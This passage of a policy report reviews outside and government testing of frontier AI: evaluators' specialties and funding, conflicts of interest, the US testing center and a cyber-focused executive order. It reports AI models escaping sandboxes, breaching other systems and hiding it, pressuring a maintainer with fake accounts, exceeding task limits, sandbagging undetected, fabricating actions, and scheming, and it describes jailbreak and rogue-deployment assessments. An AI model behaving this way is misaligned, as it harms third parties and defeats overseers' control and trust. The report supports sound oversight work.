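The only entry for Google DeepMind is Gray Swan's test of Gemini 3.7 Flash, which is older than Gemini 4. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services. The entry therefore does not show whom Google DeepMind invites to test a model before release, or whether all three companies rely on the same evaluators.

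### The dispute over leaving the choice to developers

Developers know things about their models that outsiders could hardly learn from two weeks of prompting. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model receives a copy of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and must find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. The company is unlikely to hand that material to an outside evaluator. When Anthropic reviewed the training of Mythos 5.1, it found that some exercises had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and that this behavior had spread to other exercises. It removed the faulty exercises from later training runs.

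Developers can also move faster than outsiders. Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten weeks after the card for Mythos 5.1. If outsiders could start only once a model was finished, the 20 business days in the European code would take up four of those ten weeks.

Security is another reason for caution. In July 2026, during the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute reported no real-world harm but called the incident serious (AISI, 2026). Anthropic then found that Claude models had reached real organizations' systems in three incidents among 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside evaluation partner, that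 had left test systems connected to the internet.

But developers' own controls failed too. The Next Web reports that in late July, hundreds of OpenAI agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face and worked together to conceal it. These incidents are a better argument for stricter security wherever people run dangerous tests than for keeping the tests inside the company.

Outsiders also catch problems that developers miss. One of Anthropic's partners found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, by exploiting a weakness in the sandbox. The partner then found that Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June, had used the same exploit. Anthropic rates the incident low in severity but acknowledges that its internal evaluations missed it.

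A more serious charge is that companies pick convenient examiners. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that would stop a company from shopping around for a favorable auditor. There is little public evidence that companies do this. Anthropic left out the UK institute a few weeks after the July incident, but that could reflect either a security concern or a wish to avoid a critical examiner, and the institute tested the next Mythos model.

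Companies also publish unfavorable results from outside testers. According to Futurum Group, the UK institute found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes went beyond its assigned task, even when the limits were explicit, and carried out simulated supply-chain attacks. Anthropic published a test in which a stronger version of Gray Swan's attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and its fallback model when some protections were off.

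Developers also report unwelcome findings of their own. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that when OpenAI pushes the model to evade its monitors, it can deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. Still, such disclosures cannot show how often companies withhold or soften bad results.

There is better evidence that developers decide what counts as a failure. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks in Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. In ten of them, the testers had split an attack into requests that looked harmless individually. In four of those ten, they built a working exploit with help from a weaker model. Anthropic, which sells the model, decided what counted as a break. It concluded, perhaps rightly, that its policy allowed the individual requests and that weaker models could probably have produced similar results on their own.

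A similar problem arose over AI research in November. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In its September card, Anthropic had treated a sustained twofold speedup due to AI as a sign that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either, and Mowshowitz objected. METR's central estimate was just below twofold and its upper estimate was well above it, so an independent judge could have reached either conclusion.

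OpenAI has faced the same criticism. Transformer wrote that the public had only the company's word that GPT-5.5 was safe to release. *GPT-6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a LessWrong post, disputes several conclusions in GPT-6 Astra's system card, including OpenAI's claim that the model cannot hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Outsiders can use published documents to challenge such claims, but they need access to the model to test the claims properly.

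Developers could protect their secrets without controlling what auditors test or what they conclude. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors choose their own measures and adjust the audit's scope when problems appear, and that companies get the chance to correct factual errors. The company's board could receive the full report and the public a redacted version.

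## What third-party evaluators specialize in

Developers choose their outside testers from a small field. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people outside the companies worked full-time on safety tests of the most advanced models. That figure includes government institutes, and the UK institute alone reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Most private evaluators are nonprofits that concentrate on one type of risk or one method, so testing in a domain can depend on a few dozen people. The field may be somewhat larger than it looks, because developers do not always name their outside testers. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions third-party tests without saying who ran them.

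### Autonomy and deception

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Most of its research has measured agents' ability to do computer tasks, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research.

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used those models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR assessed whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It tested the agents' abilities with six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a complex program without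 seeing its source code, and they managed this for programs that would take a human weeks. To judge how agents behave, METR collected incidents from system cards, private company reports and its own tests. One of its researchers also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, which ran from August to October.

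In reaching its conclusions, METR put little weight on benchmarks of what models tend to do or on misbehavior in artificial scenarios. Apollo Research, which specializes in testing for deception, has relied heavily on such scenarios. It looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 sets of tests for system cards between August 2024 and July 2026.

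Apollo ran 26 evaluations of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to test whether the model could act covertly and whether it tended to. The model behaved deceptively in some scenarios and regularly reasoned about the purpose of the tests. In July 2026 Apollo reported that it had compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and earlier versions of the same model, and had found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming. This result is reassuring only to the extent that the models used for comparison were low-risk themselves.

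Apollo's results are also harder to interpret when models recognize that they are being tested, which Meta's Muse Spark did more often than any model Apollo had tested before. In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI studied a training method that greatly reduced scheming in tests but did not eliminate it. Those results were also harder to interpret because the models could recognize the tests.

### Biology and cyberattacks

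SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters off. SecureBio's best-known benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, such as why an experiment failed. The newer version scored 52.0%, higher than every human expert who had taken the test, though experts often answered only some of the questions. Its performance on computer-based protein design tasks was less clear, mainly because it refused many of them.

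Three SecureBio biologists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, also spent about 22 hours questioning the two versions. The models usually redirected dangerous questions toward safer topics, but SecureBio still considered it a critical concern that they could help experts plan sophisticated work. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get past the safeguards. Organizations such as Gray Swan, Haize Labs and FAR.AI specialize in that kind of testing.

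In *SecureBio AI*, a review of the organization's year, two of its leaders, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), call the link between these scores and real-world danger an open question. A model that can explain why a virus culture failed may save a biologist weeks of work, or it may only repeat what a colleague would have said.

Irregular, an Israeli company founded in 2023, tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, many older cyber benchmarks have become too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. The company's new benchmark gives a model a security objective on real, current software or hardware. No flaws are planted, so the model may have to find a zero-day, a flaw that even the manufacturer does not know about.

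Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 benchmark challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Success on hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category. GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days, including some in widely used software. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though it did not break into fully hardened ones.

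### Model internals, manipulation and the smaller specialists

Transluce, a nonprofit launched in October 2024, specializes in building AI tools that search for unexpected behavior in other models and help people understand what happens inside them. According to Transluce's *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, the nonprofit tested OpenAI's o3 before release and found that the model persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users.

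Transluce has also trained AI agents to write realistic prompts that bring out rare behaviors in open-weight models. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruiting page, describes this as a way to estimate the minimum rate of a behavior. Using this method, Transluce found that some models could recommend self-harm to users. Evaluators can also inspect the internals of open-weight models, but according to Brundage and colleagues, they rarely if ever see those of unreleased commercial models. Transluce can therefore use its specialty least on the models that companies are about to release.

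FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022, works on manipulation, for which Anthropic's September card listed no outside tester. It found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. After FAR.AI informed Google, the company built its own manipulation tests and reduced Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). Apart Research ran a six-month task force to develop manipulation tests for the EU AI Office, which enforces Europe's rules for advanced models.

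### Money and staff

The table shows who funds these organizations and how large they are. Most of the figures come from the organizations' own publications, including Apollo Research (2026), Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. The staff numbers for METR and Apollo are January 2026 estimates by Brundage and colleagues. Irregular's headcount comes from the database Startupim and is doubtful, since Irregular has described itself as a small team. A dash marks a missing figure.

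| Organization | Main domain | Main sources of money | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Autonomy and AI research | Donations, including from the UK institute; a small EU contract | 21–50 |
| Apollo Research | Deception and scheming | Investors, with some philanthropy | 15–20 |
| SecureBio | Biology | Grants, licenses sold to developers, US and EU contracts | AI team tripled in 2025 |
| Irregular | Cyberattacks | $80 million from investors; millions a year in revenue | 125 (September 2026) |
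| Transluce | Model internals and automated testing | Donations; about 20% earned revenue; sought $11 million for one year | – |
| FAR.AI | Manipulation and safeguards | More than $30 million from several funders | – |

METR has the strictest rule on funding. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use large amounts of free access to the companies' models, which would otherwise be a substantial expense. In January 2026, Apollo separated from its nonprofit sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social mission, because it did not think a nonprofit could meet the growing demand for its work. It reserves one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders.

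Some evaluators also help make models or AI products safer, which raises a different conflict of interest. SecureBio has given developers training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics to remove from training data, and several of the most advanced models reflect that work. Apollo sells a product that monitors coding agents. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, so Andersen could audit work it had helped design.

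SecureBio could likewise end up testing whether its own filtering lists worked. Neither its published assessment of GPT-5.5 nor Irregular's of GPT-6 Astra reads as lenient. But both evaluators work with the developer whose model they assessed, and outsiders have little way of knowing what the assessments left out.

### Why evaluators stay in their domains

Expertise in these domains grows with practice. In a job notice for a London role, Apollo Research told applicants they would test models from the major developers every couple of weeks and gain an intuition for the models' behavior that almost nobody else has. A new competitor could hire good engineers but would have trouble getting that experience.

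Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes a more general case for specialists. A developer has a commercial reason to fix a model that cheats at coding, because customers notice. It has less reason to look for well-hidden scheming, which might not affect the product. An outside specialist can bring together the necessary skills and spread the cost of research over several developers. Apollo acknowledges that this works only if many developers take part, and it would benefit if they did.

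Good tests are also expensive to build. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a client who wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws, known as zero-days. To build the test responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. A flaw also loses its value for the test once its details become public.

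One AI company told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws. Irregular's benchmark also avoids the need to buy zero-days, but it uses systems chosen for testing. The drawback is that a failed attempt is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or the system may have no flaw within reach.

Running the tests has also become more expensive. UK AISI (the UK institute) and Irregular found that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times as much text processing on cyber tasks, so a tester who stops at the old limit may underestimate them. The higher cost favors organizations that already own a set of tests, because they can spend their money on running it. SecureBio licenses its tests to several developers and publishes results for models from nine companies.

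Secure facilities make entering a domain even more expensive. An organization that finds working zero-days has to keep them secret until the manufacturer fixes them. It also needs a test network that a capable model cannot leave, and people or software to watch for escape attempts. A biology evaluator needs different precautions because its questions and answers could help an attacker.

Funders often pay for work on a named domain. For the EU AI Office, METR is contracted to work on loss of control and SecureBio on biology, while FAR.AI and Apart Research work on manipulation. Founders Pledge gave FAR.AI $500,000 and Apart $200,000 because it thought regulators needed tests for more than the obvious risks. Its grants show that funders can start work in a neglected domain for fairly little money, with the FAR.AI grant equal to the price of five to ten zero-days at the rates Canal quotes.

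Repeat business then keeps evaluators in the same specialties. Twelve of the 16 entries on Apollo's list concern OpenAI models, three concern Anthropic's and one concerns Meta's. Apollo Research says it ran evaluations for all major labs in 2025, but its list for that year includes only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the list may leave out some clients. Each test also provides a baseline for the next. Apollo could compare GPT-5.5 with two earlier OpenAI models, while a new evaluator would have to test the older models first or report a score with nothing to compare it to.

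The boundaries between evaluators' specialties can shift. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes plans to explore how AI systems are likely to behave, which brings METR closer to Apollo's specialty. This makes sense because assessing the risk of rogue deployments involves both an AI system's ability and its motive. METR already had access to companies and a record of agents' behavior, so it could expand into this area far more easily than into virology.

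### When a domain depends on one or two organizations

Specialists' work is difficult to check. In biology, several developers rely on the same questions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. SecureBio's virology test was one of the three most common sets. High scores from three companies on this test are not three independent measurements of the danger. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, also helped pay for the test, according to its *Latest from the FMF*.

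Irregular and the UK institute could in principle check each other's cybersecurity tests, but they may share some mistakes because they also work together. Their joint finding about larger processing budgets, for example, will probably shape how both of them test.

Deception has a similar problem, though here the specialist, Apollo, has corrected itself. A research note on Apollo's list reports that Apollo's tests for the precursors of scheming did not predict the results of its later scheming tests very well. Apollo deserves credit for publishing this, but readers should not have to depend on an evaluator to find its own mistakes. METR's move into this area may help, particularly because METR weighs the evidence differently.

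Evaluators also use some of the same software. More than 25 organizations, including METR, Apollo and Anthropic, have used Transluce's Docent tool to analyze what agents did during tests. If Docent tended to miss a certain type of misbehavior, several evaluators could miss it too. But sharing the tool saves each of them the work of building one, which is probably worth the risk for organizations with a few dozen staff.

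Small organizations also have trouble keeping pace. Evaluators told Axios that they were getting far less time to test models before release, sometimes days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the company's typical turnaround as 48 to 72 hours, during which it runs thousands of simulations or more on the new model and an older one for comparison.

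Brundage and colleagues add that companies sometimes update a model during testing, which invalidates the earlier results. Evaluators who cannot test everything choose partly by how risky a system seems and partly by how much they expect to learn. They may therefore choose a novel project over a routine retest of a familiar risk.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that many of these difficulties arise because evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side". This can affect what the public learns. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, METR acknowledges that it tried to avoid conspicuous comparisons between the four companies' capabilities or safety. A reader who commented on the report noted that, according to a footnote, companies could withdraw at any time without the public knowing. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer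 disclosure standards for future assessments. For now, someone choosing between the four companies' products would learn little from the report about which company had the weakest controls.

The events of July 2026 show how quickly a domain can lose testing capacity. Irregular traced most of its problems to a single test scenario, in which models from several developers mistook a real website for part of the exercise. This happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, but it affected all of these developers because they used the same evaluator. By August 4, Irregular had paused the affected evaluations. The UK institute had also stopped a set of cyber tests after a separate incident, according to OpenAI (2026). Two of the main outside testers of cyberattack skills had suspended part of their work within days of each other. Both also tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in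 September, so the interruption was probably short.

A specialist's priorities can also change. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that evaluations had become the organization's second priority, behind research into how scheming arises. Apollo reasoned that tests of current models cannot show what the next generation will do. It still called evaluation campaigns central to its research, and it tested GPT-5.6 Sol two months later, so coverage has not visibly suffered. In late September, Apollo argued that meaningful outside testing requires evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. If Apollo acted on that view and stopped testing finished models from outside, developers would have to find another deception specialist or do without one.

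The effect of such a loss depends on who else is testing. With the earlier illustrative numbers, losing one of two testers about doubles the chance that a hazard goes unnoticed, and losing the only tester makes it certain that the hazard will be missed. A specialist may also turn down a particular model, as when Apollo declined in February 2026 to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

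Organizations that share a funder risk shrinking at the same time. SecureBio has a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI, which helped METR build the program-copying benchmark, received $22.7 million from the same funder in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. METR has more donors, so it is less vulnerable if one of them stops giving.

### Auditing a whole company

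Brundage and colleagues describe several ways that even accurate specialist tests can give a misleading picture of a company. The tested model may be the safest of many that the company runs. The company may later connect the model to new tools or loosen a filter. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous when combined. Or the company may protect its public product well but its stored model files poorly, so a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

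Brundage and colleagues propose audits that cover a company's models, security systems, computing hardware and decision-making. In its week with GPT-5.5, SecureBio tested what two versions of the model knew about biology with the filters off. A company auditor would also ask which other versions existed, whether the filters worked in the released product, who could copy the model's files, and who had decided that the model was safe enough. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, they knew of no outside assessment that had explicitly examined a leading AI company's safety culture.

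Miles Brundage leads AVERI, which launched in January 2026 and promotes this type of audit. AVERI has run a pilot with Google DeepMind in which the company could not see the evaluator's test prompts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The pilot addresses one obstacle to outside testing but is much narrower than an audit of a company. AVERI also endorsed the Illinois law that will require the largest developers to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028.

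AVERI has an obvious interest in promoting audits, but METR reached a similar conclusion from its own exercise. It considers regular assessments of a company much more promising for misalignment risks than assessments of one model at release. The agreement is not fully independent, since METR employees helped write Brundage's paper, but METR had by then tried the approach at four companies. METR's report also shows that a specialist can examine much more than a model while staying within one domain.

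The current field could not audit every leading developer at the highest level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe, though they think broad coverage at the lower levels is probably achievable. Either way, a company's auditor would still need virologists and hackers, and Brundage and colleagues expect lead auditors to hire subcontractors with different skills. Several auditing firms could therefore rely on the same SecureBio tests.

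## How government mandates decide what national institutes test

Whoever controls a government institute's mandate decides which domains it tests. That may be a legislature, a minister or a parent department. A private evaluator such as SecureBio can choose a domain itself and then look for funding. In the European Union, the list of domains developed from legislation. In Britain and the United States, the government can change the list with an announcement, and both governments have done so since February 2025.

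### The US center's changing mission

The US center began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Congress had not written the center's duties into law by July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so each administration has been able to redefine them. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded Joe Biden's main executive order on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift since then from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. The center's latest name, CAISSI, uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

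According to its NIST web page, the center is responsible for two kinds of testing. The first covers demonstrable risks to national security, such as cyber, biological and chemical risks. The second covers how capable adversaries' AI systems are, how widely other countries adopt them, and whether they contain backdoors or spread foreign influence. The page does not list loss of control, manipulation of users or emotional dependence. However, its examples are not exhaustive, and the center's research blog has a post about AI agents that cheat on tests.

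The foreign part of the mandate shows that politics can directly create a testing domain. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan told the center to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. A year later the center had reportedly stopped publishing such findings in its evaluations of Chinese models, according to Khanna (2026), a letter to the Commerce Secretary from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. No one had announced that the domain was closed, and readers of the center's latest evaluations could not tell whether it still tests for censorship.

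The center depends on agreements with developers to test American models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Tom's Hardware reported at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to match the administration's priorities. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST says developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. These are better conditions than most third-party evaluators get.

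The announcement of the May agreements soon disappeared from the government's website. A Reuters report carried by ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found no official explanation. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the center had been told to take the announcement down while the White House worked out a new executive order on AI.

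### Limits on the center's reports and independence

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed that order, Amrith Ramkumar reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. The center would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes Ramkumar's article.

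The pause was only partial at first. NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that Z.ai released a week after the *Journal* article. In July, the center and the UK institute published a joint cyber assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Both reports fit the mandate to assess foreign AI. Reports on Chinese models also reveal no secrets of American companies, which may be why they continued for longer. By November, the Associated Press had reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

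Members of both parties objected. In a letter (Budd, 2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the center publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify the limits on reports and the leadership changes.

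The center's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The Associated Press puts the center's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan. It estimates that the UK institute has almost six times as much money as the center and more than three times the staff.

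Control has also moved closer to the president. According to Reuters, citing The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the center around April 2026. The three officials whom the administration then planned to move to the White House would report to them. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press described an informal reporting line to a White House office, based on accounts from two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

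Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the tech industry. Others thought closeness to the president might bring the center more prominence and money. The AP report gives no example of an altered finding, and since the center no longer publishes, outsiders would have trouble spotting one.

A center that reports to Commerce alone may not have much influence either. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The center seems to have tested Mythos a few days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. But Transformer concludes that the center's evaluations had little effect on the decision. Transformer also found that the system cards for those models and for GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none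 found by the US center. The center may have found problems it could not disclose, so the cards are a better measure of its public contribution than of its skill.

Legislation could make the mandate harder to change. In late June a House committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the center's current duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft would authorize $100 million and let the center license private auditors. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's main job is to promote economic growth.

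### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump's order of June 2, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a separate testing process for one domain. It never mentions the US center, although the agencies in charge must consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST. The process works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities. The order gave them 60 days.
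2. They set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", the organizations that receive a model early.
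5. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

The order says that none of this authorizes a mandatory license or approval for new models. A developer can therefore refuse to give the government access to a covered model, or can release the model regardless of what the government finds.

The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners. Public release may come later, although some news accounts describe the 30 days as the period before it. Thirty days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a one-week test would satisfy it. A developer that gave the full 30 days would provide about 21 working days, close to the 20 in the European code.

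Developers can decline to provide access but cannot opt out of the assessment. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the NSA can assess any model and share the result with its developer only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that a company could neither see nor contest the benchmark behind its label.

The Trump administration finalized its voluntary AI safety tests by August 3, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). A few days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' systems. A White House official did not explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report results. A day later, the White House went over the framework with company staff. It planned to give the details only to participating companies, according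 to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026), which left researchers and allied governments to guess what the framework contained.

On September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still secret. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right had asked for its publication, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. On October 13, Conner (2026) still found no public version in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which could affect what the UK institute gets to test.

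The program may not have been running by the end of August. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that month on a talk by Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, who did not say whether any company had provided an unreleased model. "Access" could mean either testing a model for dangerous abilities or using it in the NSA's own work. The agency was already trying out versions of Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

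The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the program as voluntary in name only. The order does not support that reading, but a company that had watched the government force Mythos and Fable offline in June might well hesitate to refuse a request from the NSA.

### What a cyber-only trigger leaves out

Suppose a developer's model is mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. The model would fall below the threshold, so the order's 30-day access would not apply. The US center could still test it under its own agreement with the developer, since biosecurity is in the center's mandate. The result would depend on a small office with no permanent director and might never become public.

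Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, raised this problem on the day of the order in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien). He called the focus on cyber capabilities understandable but recommended that the threshold also reflect chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and models' ability to speed up AI research. Otherwise, he said, the government could overlook other dangers until they materialized.

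The trigger also leaves out some models with dangerous hacking abilities. Joe O'Brien, also of the institute, notes that companies use their most capable models internally, often long before release, and never release some of them. The order counts its 30 days back from a planned release, so the period never begins for a model that stays inside the company. O'Brien wants the benchmark to cover these models anyway. A company's staff can misuse such a model, thieves can steal it, and it can act on its own, as METR's study of rogue deployments assumes.

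Models with open weights are also exempt. Three people familiar with the policy told Politico that the review would focus on top products from US developers (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The government can download an open model and test it without anyone's permission, so it may lose little information through the exemption. But a test after release comes too late to prevent misuse, because nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write cyber exploits.

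The benchmark measures what a model can do but gives little evidence of what it tends to do. In the incidents disclosed in late July, OpenAI's agents had the skill to break into Hugging Face and did so without anyone asking them to. A classified test of hacking ability would have shown that they were capable of the break-in, but predicting that they would attempt it unasked would have taken a test of behavior, which the order does not call for.

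There are still good reasons to start with cyberattacks. Few private evaluators know as much as the NSA about how real intrusions work, and CISA is in contact with the utilities and hospitals that would suffer. A test of one well-understood skill is also easier to build in 60 days than a test of every danger. But the choice adds another tester to one of the most heavily tested domains, alongside the developers, the UK institute, Irregular and the US center. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, a fourth tester for cyberattacks is worth more than a first tester elsewhere only if cyberattacks matter 37 times as much. If the NSA could use its classified knowledge to find half of the hazards that the other three could not find, the figure would fall to about nine. The case for the NSA therefore depends on it testing differently from everyone else, and outsiders cannot check whether it does.

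### One agency that sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark contains a mistake, no outside expert can catch it. Bearman made a related point in June, that the process has no apparent role for third-party evaluators and that government staff alone may not keep up with the number of new models.

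The order is slightly ambiguous about what the NSA's director decides. It has three agencies jointly build the benchmark and set the threshold, then assigns "such a determination" to the director, which could mean the threshold, the decision about each model, or both. Sharing responsibility would address some of the criticism if the other two agencies could challenge the NSA. But the Brennan Center describes CISA as badly weakened, with a third of its staff gone and nearly all of its senior career officials forced out. The Treasury has no obvious expertise in testing AI models for hacking skills.

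The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centers work for the government under long-term contracts and already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on AI companies for money. However, they do rely on the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA. An assessor from one of these centers could catch a technical error in the benchmark but might be slower to tell the department that the threshold was wrong. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none.

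### Whether TRAINS divides the domains

The US government already had a body that could have assigned domains to agencies. In November 2024 the US center set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the subjects as radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The first members included the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories.

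The announcement assigns no domain to any member, not even nuclear risks to the Energy Department, whose laboratories are the natural testers because they design and maintain nuclear weapons. Each agency contributes its own expertise, and the agencies develop tests and carry out risk assessments together. In May 2026, NIST updated the page to say that more than ten agencies now took part. It also said that month that evaluators from across government could join the center's tests.

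TRAINS therefore looks like a pool of experts, and any division of domains within it is not public. A month after that update, the executive order assigned the testing of cyber capabilities to a new group without mentioning the taskforce, although the NSA and CISA belong to both. The order names no agency for the other subjects on the TRAINS list. If one of those subjects goes untested, it is hard to tell from public documents which agency should have tested it.

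### The UK institute's change from safety to security

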